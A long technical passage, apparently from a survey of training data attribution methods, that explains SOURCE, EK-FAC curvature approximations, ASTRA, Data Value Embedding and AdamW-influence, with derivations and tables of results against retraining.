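| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that an accurate approximation of the Hessian is important. The results support this, but the comparison doesn't isolate curvature because SOURCE also averages gradients over stretches of training. HYDRA may also have been at a disadvantage because the formula they give for it leaves out weight decay, which at their settings would have shrunk the contributions of the earliest updates by roughly 40%.

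The second column is perhaps the stronger evidence. Averaging over ten runs removes much of the noise from the influence function's scores and raises its LDS by half, but hardly helps HYDRA or TracIn. Their errors seem systematic, as expected if they come from leaving out curvature.

These methods work better when training is short. When Bae and colleagues trained for three epochs on data with 30% corrupted labels or targets, TracIn did better than the influence function, though SOURCE still did best. After three epochs there has been less time for forgetting, and the influence function's assumption of convergence is badly wrong.

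### Where gradient dot products still work

The dot product is best justified when only the next step matters. In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) use it to choose training data during language-model pretraining. At each step they draw more candidates than they need and score each one by how well its gradient, adjusted for the optimizer, aligns with the gradient on a small validation set. They subtract a penalty for candidates that resemble those already chosen. The score doesn't involve later updates, so there is no product of update matrices to omit. They report gains in models with 124 million and 720 million parameters.

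Many current attribution methods still use dot products over whole runs. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares raw gradients, gradients scaled to unit length and gradients adjusted for Adam. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses a TracIn-style score to trace a loss of safety back to training documents, and omits the curvature correction on the grounds that only the ranking matters. This justification is generally weak, because the LDS also measures rankings and the methods without curvature did poorly on it.

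Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found problems besides the missing curvature. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. In one setting, with 50 documents per fact and decoys worded like the query, a plain dot product of gradients ranked only 1% of a fact's documents where they belonged. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the usual loss, whose gradient on a word shrinks to zero as the model becomes confident of that word. The words that state a well-learned fact then contribute almost nothing, and averaging over the document reduces their influence further. Removing the confidence factor from the gradient and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words) in each document raised the figure to 100%.

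The two changes make the method better for search but not a better approximation to unrolling, because the altered gradient is no longer the one that the document contributed during training. In a retraining test on a different dataset of facts, removing the documents that the plain dot product ranked highest lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 7%. With the two changes, the drop was 23%. For EK-FAC, an influence function with an approximate Hessian, the changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Curvature therefore helped about as much with the changes as without them, although EK-FAC uses curvature from the finished model and not from the steps along the way.

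Dot products can also mislead about why two examples are related. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, lettered options and JSON, and measured the noise-corrected cosine similarity between gradients. The similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same type of answer, but about zero within the same benchmark when the type of answer differed. This held in models from one to 13 billion parameters and from early pretraining onwards.

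Kim and colleagues found the same preference in fine-tuning data chosen by LESS, a popular selection method built on TracIn. For MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the share of examples with lettered answers was 3.7 times as high in the selected data as in the pool. This preference may still be useful, since they acknowledge that training on the right format often raises benchmark scores. But a high influence score doesn't show that an example taught the relevant skill or knowledge. They measured only raw gradients and didn't retrain, so we don't know whether including curvature would reduce the effect of format.

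## SOURCE and the division of training into segments

Leaving out the Hessian makes unrolling fast but often inaccurate, while including it requires a Hessian-vector product and a stored copy of the parameters for every step. Bae and colleagues introduced a compromise called SOURCE in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024). SOURCE divides training into a few long segments and uses the average curvature and gradients of each one. It requires only a handful of checkpoints, but it estimates an example's average effect over the possible batch orders and loses most of the detail of any one run.

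### Averaging over batch orders

Suppose that the training program draws the B examples of each mini-batch at random, with replacement, from a dataset of N. The number of times that example z appears in a mini-batch, δ_t, is then random with an average of B/N. With 6,400 examples and mini-batches of 64, for instance, z appears 0.01 times per step on average, or once per epoch. If E[·] denotes the average over all possible draws, the sum over occurrences becomes

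E[dθ_T/dε] = − Σ_t (η_t / B) E[δ_t J_{T−1} ··· J_{t+1} g_t], with the sum over t from 0 to T − 1.

The initial parameters stay fixed. SOURCE replaces the matrices and gradients inside this average with a few summary statistics. This avoids estimating the average by training many times with different batch orders and making a backward pass through each run, which would multiply the computation of a method that already needs a lot of it.

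### From products to exponentials

The first step only regroups the sum. Divide the run into L segments. For segment i, let P_i be the product of its update matrices, and let R_i be the combined contribution of z's occurrences in that segment, carried to the segment's end. Then

dθ_T/dε = − Σ_i P_L ··· P_{i+1} R_i, with the sum over i from 1 to L.

This is still exact. The approximation comes from two assumptions that Bae and colleagues make to average P_i and R_i. They assume that within a segment the Hessian varies around a constant average H and z's gradient varies around a constant average g, and they replace the learning rate with its average η. They also treat the Hessians and gradients at different steps as statistically independent, so that the average of a product equals the product of the averages. Each update matrix then averages to I − ηH. For a segment of K steps (K counts steps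 here, not epochs), this gives

E[P] ≈ (I − ηH)^K ≈ exp(−ηKH).

The matrix exponential has the same eigenvectors as H and turns each curvature λ into e^(−ηKλ). It is close to the exact power when ηλ is small. At ηλ = 0.1, fifty steps leave 0.5% of a shift, while the exponential gives 0.7%. If ηλ is above 2, the real steps amplify a shift, but the exponential still shrinks it to almost nothing.

At each step, z contributes (η/B) × (B/N) × g = (η/N) g on average, so the batch size cancels. A contribution made j steps before the segment's last step passes through j update matrices, so

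E[R] ≈ (η/N) Σ_j (I − ηH)^j g = (1/N) (I − (I − ηH)^K) H⁻¹ g ≈ (1/N) (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g, with the sum over j from 0 to K − 1.

The middle step uses the formula for a geometric series. The result is the operator from the earlier comparison of unrolling with the influence function, now applied to one segment at a time. The full estimate is

E[dθ_T/dε] ≈ −(1/N) Σ_i exp(−η_L K_L H_L) ··· exp(−η_{i+1} K_{i+1} H_{i+1}) (I − exp(−η_i K_i H_i)) H_i⁻¹ g_i.

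SOURCE computes scores with a backward pass like that of Hara and colleagues, but takes one step per segment instead of one per SGD update. Let u start as the query's gradient at the final parameters. Beginning with the last segment, SOURCE computes uᵀ(I − exp(−ηKH))H⁻¹g for every training example and adds it to that example's score. It then replaces u with exp(−ηKH)u and repeats the calculation for the preceding segment.

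If the averages were the same in every segment, the formula would give the same result as one segment covering the whole run, so dividing the run helps only when the curvature, gradients or learning rate change. Suppose a run has three segments of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Along a direction of curvature 0.001, a mislabelled image's gradient is 1 in the first segment, 0.5 in the second and 0 in the third, because the network has memorised the image by then. Before the division by N, the three contributions are 9.75, 4.93 and 0. The influence function uses only the final gradient, so it would assign the image no effect in this direction.

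### What SOURCE loses about the actual occurrences

The two-example run with A's target at 2 shows how much batch order can matter. The table compares the exact derivative of θ_4 with a SOURCE estimate that uses one segment and averages A's gradient over all four steps.

| Order | Exact derivative | SOURCE |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| A, B, B, A | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| B, A, A, B | 0.50 | 0.59 |
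| B, A, B, A | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The exact derivative is twice as large when A comes last, because no later step halves its final push. SOURCE gives similar values for all four orders, since the order affects it only through A's average gradient. (Part of the gap between the averages comes from random reshuffling. If the program drew A and B with replacement, the exact average would be 0.59. This difference should matter much less in a large dataset.)

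The formula omits several facts about the actual occurrences:

- their positions within a segment;
- how many times the program happened to draw the example;
- the example's gradient at the moments when it came up;
- which other examples shared its mini-batches.

It also ignores correlations between steps. Even when mini-batches are drawn independently, successive parameters are close together, so their Hessians and gradients are similar.

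An example's position in training matters most in high-curvature directions, where only its latest occurrences still have much effect on the final parameters. SOURCE treats every position in a segment the same, using an average. This is correct for estimating the average effect over batch orders, but it causes errors in explaining one particular model, which requires a method that follows the actual batches of that run.

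SOURCE keeps track of which training segment an effect arises in, so it can distinguish the effects of early training from those of late training, or the effects of one dataset from those of another if the model trained on them in turn.

### The multiplier and damping

For a segment with learning rate η = 0.1 and K = 100 steps, SOURCE multiplies a gradient's component along a direction of curvature λ by (1 − e^(−10λ))/λ.

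| Curvature λ | Share of an earlier shift that survives the segment | SOURCE multiplier | Plain inverse 1/λ | Damped inverse 1/(λ + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.32 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.52 | 100 | 9.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 1,000 | 9.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | undefined | 10 |

At curvature 1, SOURCE agrees with the inverse Hessian. At curvature 0.001, the inverse Hessian is a hundred times larger than SOURCE's value, because it describes the effect after training has fully converged. A hundred steps at this learning rate can't move the parameters that far, since a constant unit gradient moves them by at most η per step, or ηK = 10 in total.

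The last column relates SOURCE to damping, which means adding a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, as Hara and colleagues did for their influence-function baseline. People often choose this constant by trial and error. Bae and colleagues show that a constant of 1/(ηK) closely reproduces the multiplier from unrolling. The damped and unrolled multipliers differ by at most about 30% when the curvature is non-negative. An influence function with this damping is therefore approximately SOURCE with one segment, except that it uses the gradients and Hessian at the end of training instead of averages.

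Damping therefore reflects how far training could have moved the parameters. With momentum β, the effective learning rate is η/(1 − β), so a learning rate of 0.03 and momentum of 0.9 give 0.3. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment described earlier, each of the three segments had 640 steps, so the damping constant is 1/(0.3 × 640) = 0.0052. A three-epoch version with a lower learning rate has a constant of 0.10, about twenty times as large. Shorter training needs more damping because the parameters have had less time to move along flat directions.

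### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

The formula needs a function of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and computing them directly is impossible for a large network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian alone has a trillion entries. SOURCE uses an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which works as follows:

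1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. This keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. Its eigenvalues are never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are.
2. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own separate matrix.
3. For each layer, compute two small matrices. One, A, is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector of inputs to the layer. The other, S, is the average of ssᵀ, where s is the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs, using labels sampled from the model's own predictions.
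4. Treat a and s as independent. The layer's matrix then has entries that are products of an entry of A and an entry of S, and its eigenvectors come from combining the eigenvectors of A with those of S.
5. Keep these eigenvectors, but replace each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient measured along that eigenvector.

For the layer with a million weights, A and S each have a million entries, and there are a million corrected eigenvalues. The program can express a gradient in terms of the eigenvectors, multiply each component by (1 − e^(−ηKλ))/λ, and convert back without forming the trillion-entry matrix.

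The EK-FAC approximation has no negative eigenvalues, which keeps the exponentials from growing. But this also means SOURCE with EK-FAC can only preserve or shrink a shift, so it can't represent the amplification of early shifts that Belrose and Scherlis measured.

Convolutional layers, which slide the same weights over different parts of an image, require the further assumptions that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and have the same statistics. Optimizers such as AdamW complicate the calculation because they rescale the gradient differently for each parameter. The eigenvectors of the rescaled Hessian don't have EK-FAC's convenient structure, so Bae and colleagues use only that matrix's diagonal entries for the exponential and keep EK-FAC for the inverse.

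### Checkpoints and computation

In most experiments, Bae and colleagues saved six checkpoints and divided training into three equal segments. They averaged the training gradients, the matrices A and S, and the corrected eigenvalues over the checkpoints in each segment. For the earlier example of a 30,000-step run with 10⁸ parameters, six checkpoints take 2.4 GB, while saving the parameters at every step would take 12 TB.

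An influence function with EK-FAC computes curvature statistics and training gradients at one checkpoint. SOURCE computes them at every checkpoint it uses, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much computation. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment and computes the statistics and gradients once per segment, at that average, which takes about three times as much computation as the influence function. With scores from a single run on Fashion-MNIST, the faster version achieved three quarters of the full version's gain in LDS over the influence function with half the full version's computation.

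SOURCE requires saved checkpoints and recorded learning rates. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) address the common case where only the finished model is available. They propose, as a standard, training that model further and measuring its sensitivity to each example. Existing gradient-based methods approximate this standard in different ways. The sensitivity of the finished model to an example differs from the effect the example had during the original training.

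The other main limitation is the assumption that average curvature and gradients stay constant within each segment. Bae and colleagues warn that both may change drastically during a large language model's pretraining. Using more segments would help but would take more computation, and Bae and colleagues leave choosing the boundaries automatically to later work.

### Tests against retraining in 2024

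Bae and colleagues tested models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. These included small networks for regression and for handwritten digits, the image classifier ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the language model BERT on three text-classification tasks, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. For the main comparison, they retrained the models on random halves of the data.

When every method used a single training run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on all tasks. When they averaged the scores over ten runs, it was still highest on every task except CIFAR-10. The Fashion-MNIST results, some of which appeared in the previous section, show the size of the differences:

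| Method | LDS, one run | LDS, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Faster SOURCE | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

TRAK applies a formula similar to the influence function's to randomly compressed gradients. Another baseline involved retraining the network on 512 random halves of the data and, for each example, comparing the average query value between runs that included it and runs that left it out. Its LDS was 0.11, which shows how hard it is to isolate one example's effect from noise even with hundreds of training runs. An LDS of 0.53 is good by that standard but leaves much of the ordering unexplained.

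The comparison probably makes SOURCE look somewhat better than it is. Bae and colleagues gave their influence function a damping constant of only 10⁻⁸, which allows it to multiply gradients in nearly flat directions by up to 100 million. SOURCE limits this amplification automatically. Some of its advantage may therefore come from sensible damping rather than from following the course of training, although three segments usually did better than one. The experiments also don't compare SOURCE with the exact average derivative, so they don't measure how much error the exponentials and the independence assumption add.

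All methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example, probably because of noise in the retrained models. Influence functions predicted this effect very well for linear models at their exact optimum, where there is no such noise.

SOURCE had its clearest advantage where the influence function's assumptions fail. One such case is the three-epoch training on corrupted data from the previous section. In another test, Bae and colleagues trained models in two stages, took queries from the second stage's data, and asked how the first stage's data affected them. They used two datasets for this:

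- A small network trained for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees.
- ResNet-50, which had already trained on other images, trained for 30 epochs on cartoons, photographs and sketches, and then for 10 epochs on art paintings.

With one segment per stage, SOURCE estimates the first-stage effect by computing R_1 and multiplying it by the second-stage factor exp(−η_2 K_2 H_2), which shrinks it. The influence function cannot separate the stages, so Bae and colleagues pooled the two datasets for it. Across the unconverged and two-stage tests, SOURCE with one run usually beat the other methods even when they averaged over ten runs. These tests are stronger evidence than the main comparison that modelling the training path helps, because the influence function's formula is wrong here for a known reason.

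Bae and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring examples support a prediction. They chose 100 test examples that the model classified correctly with all five seeds. For each test example, they removed the training examples that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained with three seeds and checked whether the model misclassified the test example on average. They tried six removal sizes, for up to 1,800 training runs per method. SOURCE caused more misclassifications than the other methods on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, the text task RTE and the two-stage digits, with a larger margin on the digits.

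On CIFAR-10, SOURCE did best on the removal test but not on the ten-run LDS. The removal test uses only the top of the ranking, while the LDS adds up the scores of half the dataset, so a few badly inflated scores can distort the result.

### The long-training limit

The table of multipliers suggests that SOURCE should turn into the influence function as ηK grows, at least in directions with positive curvature. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved in 2025 that the exact unrolled derivative does this too, without assuming that the loss is convex or has a unique minimum. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

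- The program draws mini-batches independently, and the learning rate falls towards zero so that its sum is infinite but the sum of its squares is finite.
- The parameters and the derivative stay bounded during training.
- The Hessian of the average loss and the example's gradient are bounded and don't change abruptly as the parameters move.
- Training converges to local minima and not to a saddle point.
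- At these minima, the example's gradient has no component in directions where the average loss has zero curvature.
- The nonzero curvatures at the minima don't come arbitrarily close to zero.
- Gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, started near a minimum, converges to one quickly enough.

Under these conditions, dθ_T/dε approaches −(1/N) H⁺ ∇ℓ(z, θ) plus a possible component in the flat directions. Here H⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts H in directions with curvature and gives zero in the flat ones. The flat component depends on the history of the run and may never converge. In an experiment on predicting concrete strength, it hardly mattered because the query's gradient had almost no component in flat directions. For generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, the flat component is always zero, so the limit is exactly −(1/N) H⁺ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

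Mlodozeniec and colleagues state the limit without the 1/N because they intend ε = 1/N to mean removal. But the recursion they print gives the example a weight of 1 − ε, so removal corresponds to ε = 1, and adding the recursion's full result to the final parameters predicts the effect of removal. Dividing the result by N first, as they instruct, would make every predicted effect N times too small, though it would not affect a rank correlation.

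The theorem explains why the influence function can work for neural networks despite its usual derivation, and why the exact positions of occurrences matter less as training goes on. It doesn't establish how long training must be. By SOURCE's formula, a direction with curvature 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 30,000 steps to reach 95% of the influence function's value. A constant learning rate doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because each new occurrence adds a push of the same order as before and the derivative keeps fluctuating. This fits their finding that the two methods agreed better at smaller learning rates.

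The limit is also only a derivative, so it can differ from the actual effect of removing an example completely, however long training lasts, as in the earlier batch of four examples.

### Attributing a distribution of trained models

SOURCE treats the differences between training runs as noise to average away. In the same 2025 paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that these differences are part of what the data determine. A dataset and a training procedure define a probability distribution over final models, and each run draws one model from it. In their distributional training data attribution, they study how removing an example changes that distribution.

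The change may be in a query's mean, its variance, or the shape of its whole distribution. They measure the last of these with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Because the LDS averages over seeds, it tests only predictions of the mean, so they propose versions of it for the other quantities.

To estimate the new distribution without retraining, the method trains several models on the full data, computes the unrolled derivative in each run and shifts that run's query value by the predicted effect of removal. The shifted values approximate a sample from the distribution without the example. On the concrete data, the shifted values predicted for models trained on part of the dataset were closer to the results of actual retraining than the original values were, in both mean and Wasserstein distance. On MNIST, influence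 functions were used to find examples whose removal would reduce the variance of a query while hardly changing its mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

This approach requires a separate prediction for each run, since averaging the scores first would erase any effect on the variance. It also gives a reason to judge methods less harshly on single-example tests. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that a method may correctly describe how the distribution changes and still correlate poorly with individual retrained models, because retraining is noisy.

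Another derivation of the influence function does not use unrolling. It assumes that final models follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which a model's probability falls exponentially as its loss increases. When this distribution concentrates on the global minima, shifting each model by its influence function gives the best approximation to the distribution for the reweighted data, up to terms in ε². This result requires the removed example's loss to be the same at all the global minima, and SGD only resembles the random process that produces a Boltzmann distribution, so the result is more a motivation than a guarantee.

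### Better inverse-Hessian products with ASTRA

Both SOURCE and the influence function depend on accurate products of an inverse Hessian with a vector. EK-FAC only approximates these products, and more computation can't improve the approximation. Wang and colleagues (2025) remove most of the approximation error with a method called ASTRA.

Let G be the Gauss-Newton Hessian, u the query's gradient and λ now the damping constant. The aim is to find the vector x for which (G + λI)x = u. The standard iterative method, the Neumann series, starts with a guess and repeats

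x ← x − α [(G + λI)x − u],

where α is a step size. The bracket is the remaining error, so x stops changing when it is correct. Each iteration needs only a product of G with a vector, which the program estimates on a mini-batch. But progress in low-curvature directions is very slow, and the method can take thousands of iterations. Stopping after J iterations has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, for the same reason that a short training segment does. This suppresses the low-curvature parts that, as Wang and colleagues showed, good estimates need.

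ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer and multiplies each correction by EK-FAC's approximate inverse:

x ← x − α (G_EK + λI)⁻¹ [(G + λI)x − u],

where G_EK is the EK-FAC approximation of G. The approximate inverse enlarges the steps in low-curvature directions, so all directions converge at more similar speeds. An inaccurate G_EK slows this down but doesn't change the answer, because the bracket uses G itself. In the experiments, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

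To improve SOURCE in the same way, Wang and colleagues replace (I − exp(−ηKH))H⁻¹ in each segment with the damped inverse (G + I/(ηK))⁻¹, which ASTRA can compute. They still use EK-FAC for the exponentials that carry effects through later segments, since they found no evidence that improving those approximations raised the LDS.

They tested both versions on most of the same kinds of tasks as Bae and colleagues. They gave the EK-FAC influence function the damping that SOURCE implies, which makes the comparison fairer than the 2024 one. ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting. With ASTRA, influence functions reached an LDS of around 0.5 from a single run in many settings, and often 0.6 when averaged over several runs. The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the averaged LDS rose from 0.25 to 0.6.

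That gain came without any new information about the training path, so much of the influence function's poor performance on convolutional networks was due to EK-FAC's extra assumptions about them rather than the assumption of convergence. SOURCE also used EK-FAC, which may be one reason for its weaker LDS on CIFAR-10 in 2024.

The iterations have to run separately for each query and, in SOURCE, for each segment. On the small image datasets, 200 iterations with mini-batches of 256 process about 51,000 examples, or more than eight passes over the 6,144 training images, which is a substantial amount of computation at that scale. For a dataset of many millions of examples, it would be small compared with computing every example's gradient once, provided that the number of iterations doesn't grow with the size of the model. The largest model Wang and colleagues tested was GPT-2, with 300 iterations.

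## Data Value Embedding and AdamW-influence

SOURCE averages over batch orders, so it can't explain one particular run in detail. The backward pass of Hara and colleagues can, but it must go through the whole run again for each new query. Data Value Embedding avoids this by computing a vector for each occurrence of an example. The score for any later query is the inner product of that vector with the query's gradient. The method comes from the 2024 paper on single-occurrence removal by Wang and colleagues (not the Wang group behind ASTRA). In 2026, Deng and colleagues extended it from SGD to AdamW, the optimizer used to train most current language models.

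### A vector for each occurrence

For example z at step s, the vector is

e_s(z) = (η_s / B) J_{T−1} J_{T−2} ··· J_{s+1} g_s(z),

where g_s(z) is z's gradient at θ_s. This is the one-epoch estimate of Hara and colleagues, so its inner product with ∇f(θ_T) predicts how the query f changes if z is missing at step s only.

With Hessian-vector products, each occurrence would need its own forward pass. Wang and colleagues instead replace each Hessian with an average of outer products of gradients:

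H_t ≈ (1/B) Σ g_t(z) g_t(z)ᵀ, with the sum over the examples z in mini-batch t.

The outer product g gᵀ is the p × p matrix with entries g_i g_j. Multiplying it by a vector x gives (gᵀx)g, so we can compute the product without forming the matrix.

The approximation is meant for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Its exact Hessian is the outer product of the gradient with itself, minus a term that contains the second derivatives of that probability. Wang and colleagues drop the second term and call the result the Gauss-Newton approximation.

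Approximating curvature with squared gradients on the training labels is cruder than the version in EK-FAC, which samples labels from the model's own predictions. Take a yes/no classifier that gives probability q to the correct label. The curvature of its loss in the score that determines q is q(1 − q), while the squared gradient is (1 − q)². At q = 0.9 these are 0.09 and 0.01, and at q = 0.1 they are 0.09 and 0.81. The two agree on average if the model's probabilities match how often the labels occur. But a network that has memorised its training data after many epochs gives high probability to nearly all of the training labels, so the approximation then understates the curvature and how much later training reduces the influence of earlier examples.

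### The backward recurrence

Write the product J_{T−1} ··· J_{s+1} as I − M_s. The summary matrix M_s describes what the steps after s remove from a push at step s. Nothing follows the last step, so M_{T−1} = 0. The algorithm then goes from the last step to the first and does two things at each:

1. For each z in the mini-batch, compute e_s(z) = (η_s / B) (I − M_s) g_s(z).
2. Set M_{s−1} = M_s + Σ e_s(z) g_s(z)ᵀ, with the sum over the same examples.

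Multiplying I − M_s by J_s on the right gives the second line. With the outer-product approximation, this subtracts (η_s / B)(I − M_s) g_s(z) g_s(z)ᵀ, which equals e_s(z) g_s(z)ᵀ, for each z. The algorithm needs only the gradients from training, and one pass produces the vectors for all occurrences.

Writing out M_s shows how later examples affect earlier ones:

e_s(z) = (η_s / B) [ g_s(z) − Σ (g_t(z′)ᵀ g_s(z)) e_t(z′) ], with the sum over all examples z′ at steps t after s.

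Wang and colleagues give the example of a text about quantum computing. Its effect on the final model shrinks more if many similar texts follow it than if it remains one of the few on the subject, because the gradients of similar texts have large inner products with its own.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, each mini-batch has one example and all gradients have length 1. If the next ten examples have the same gradient as z, z's effect on the parameters shrinks to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its original size. If their gradients are at right angles to z's, the effect doesn't shrink. If their gradients point in exactly the opposite direction, as when texts contradict z, the effect also shrinks to 35%, because the outer product of a gradient with itself doesn't change when the gradient changes sign.

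### Projection and costs

For a model with 410 million parameters, M_s would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ entries. Random projection makes M_s much smaller by multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix with few rows, which replaces each gradient with a much shorter vector. This approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, and the final scores depend on the gradients only through those inner products.

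Gradients can be projected without first being computed in full. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's inputs and the gradient with respect to its outputs (for text, a sum of such products over positions). Ordinary training already computes both. Projecting each to 32 numbers, for example, gives a gradient of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. In their language-model experiments, Wang and colleagues used 1,024 numbers per linear layer and left out the other layers. They also treated layers as independent, so each has its own small summary matrix. They give no guarantee on how much error projection adds over a whole run.

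They measured the computational requirements on Pythia-410M, a language model they trained on 1% of the Pile, a large collection of text. They compared these with the requirements of LoGRA, an efficient influence function that also projects gradients.

| After training, on one A100 GPU | Data Value Embedding | LoGRA |
|---|---|---|
| Examples processed per second | 668 | 42 |
| Peak GPU memory | 0.84 GB | 63.6 GB |
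| Disk storage | 171 GB | 170 GB |

LoGRA is slower because it computes every example's gradient again at the final parameters. Data Value Embedding saves the gradients during training. The speed comparison excludes this stage, which took 64.6 GB of GPU memory. Wang and colleagues argue that saving the gradients adds little time, since writing to disk can run alongside training. Storage is a bigger problem when data is repeated, because Data Value Embedding needs a gradient for every occurrence of an example, while LoGRA keeps one vector per example. Ten epochs would therefore take Data Value Embedding ten times the space of one.

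The backward pass can also run on several segments of training in parallel. Each segment produces vectors and the product of its update matrices. These products then extend the vectors from earlier segments to the end of training. This reduces the running time but not the total computation. It also gives each example's effect on intermediate checkpoints, which shows how the effect changes during training.

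### Tests with SGD

Wang and colleagues tested the scores against retraining on 10% of MNIST, using plain SGD and unprojected gradients. For 100 training images, they retrained a small convolutional network for ten epochs with the same batch order, leaving out one image at a time. When the image was left out of only the last epoch, the scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the true effects. This is the easiest case, because few steps follow an occurrence in the last epoch. When the image was left out of every epoch, the sum of its scores had a correlation of 0.68. In a similar test on a simpler network, the influence function had almost no correlation with either effect.

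They also prove an error bound for non-convex losses that doesn't grow with the number of steps T. The proof assumes a learning rate of C/√(Tt) at step t, for a constant C, and curvature that falls as 1/√t. The learning rates then add up to at most 2C for any T, so the bound gives little information about runs in which the parameters keep moving. The bound also stays constant as T grows, while the effect of one occurrence of an example shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so for a long enough run an estimate of zero would have a smaller error bound.

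A practical test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them mislabelled. A randomly chosen mislabelled image scored as more harmful than a correctly labelled one 67% of the time, against 65% for the influence function and 76% for a method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours. The scores were more useful for choosing which training images to keep. Training on the best-scoring 20% of images gave 39% accuracy, compared with 35% for a random 20% and at most 35% for the six other methods.

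### When in training examples matter most

In the Pythia-410M run, Wang and colleagues found three phases in the average influence of a batch on the final model's validation loss. Influence was very high briefly at the start, then low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. They attribute the early peak to large gradients that soon shrink, so that later steps erase little of their effect. Gradients in the middle of training are about as large as later ones, but more steps follow them and reduce their effect.

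There are two reasons for caution about these phases. First, the influence scores are divided by the learning rate, which rose from a low value over the first 2,000 steps and later fell, so the very first and last batches had smaller effects than the curve suggests. Second, the formula assumes SGD, but the run used AdamW. AdamW divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so a large early gradient doesn't produce a correspondingly large step.

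In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on the formula, Wang and colleagues trained the same model while choosing half of the candidates for each batch by how well their gradients aligned with a validation gradient. Doing this only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 achieved 96% of the improvement from doing it throughout, with less than a fifth of the extra computation. Selecting only in the brief first phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half of the improvement. So the timing of data selection matters, at least in this run.

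The pattern also depends on the model's starting weights and the data. When they continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, influence didn't rise towards the end. When they trained it for three epochs on WikiText-103, a much smaller dataset, the late rise came back. They think this is because the model overfits when it sees a small dataset repeatedly.

Repetition changed the ranking of individual texts too. In another GPT-2 run on WikiText-103, the query was a copy of a training text about a military video game. The highest-scoring training text was a different one, about the history of war, after the first epoch, but the copied text ranked first after the second and third. This is only one query, but it fits the idea that an example's early influence can fade until the model trains on it again.

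### Why AdamW needs a larger state

AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of gradients (m) and one of squared gradients (v). Let ḡ_t be the average gradient of mini-batch t. With all operations entry by entry, the update is

m_t = β_1 m_{t−1} + (1 − β_1) ḡ_t,

v_t = β_2 v_{t−1} + (1 − β_2) ḡ_t²,

θ_{t+1} = (1 − η_t α) θ_t − η_t m̂_t / (√v̂_t + c).

Here α is the weight decay and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark averages that have been divided by 1 − β_1^{t+1} or 1 − β_2^{t+1} to correct for starting at zero.

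In SGD, removing an example from a mini-batch shifts the updated parameters by a multiple of the example's gradient, but this isn't true in AdamW. Suppose that at the first step a parameter's mini-batch gradient is 2, of which one example contributes 1.5. Then m̂ and √v̂ are both 2, so the parameter moves by η. Without the example, the gradient, m̂ and √v̂ are all 0.5, so the parameter still moves by η. The SGD formula predicts a difference of 1.5η, while the true difference at this step is zero. The two runs now have different moving averages, however, which will make their later steps differ.

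Deng and colleagues therefore change the mini-batch gradient, not the parameters, and follow the change through θ, m and v together. They call the result AdamW-influence. Let Δθ, Δm and Δv be the first-order changes from leaving z out at step s. All three are zero before that step. At step s,

Δm_s = −(1 − β_1) g_s / B and Δv_s = −2(1 − β_2) ḡ_s g_s / B.

At each later step the mini-batch is the same in both runs, so the gradient changes only because the parameters have changed:

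Δm_t = β_1 Δm_{t−1} + (1 − β_1) H_t Δθ_t,

Δv_t = β_2 Δv_{t−1} + 2(1 − β_2) ḡ_t (H_t Δθ_t).

From step s onwards, the parameters change by

Δθ_{t+1} = (1 − η_t α) Δθ_t − η_t (D_t Δm̂_t − S_t Δv̂_t),

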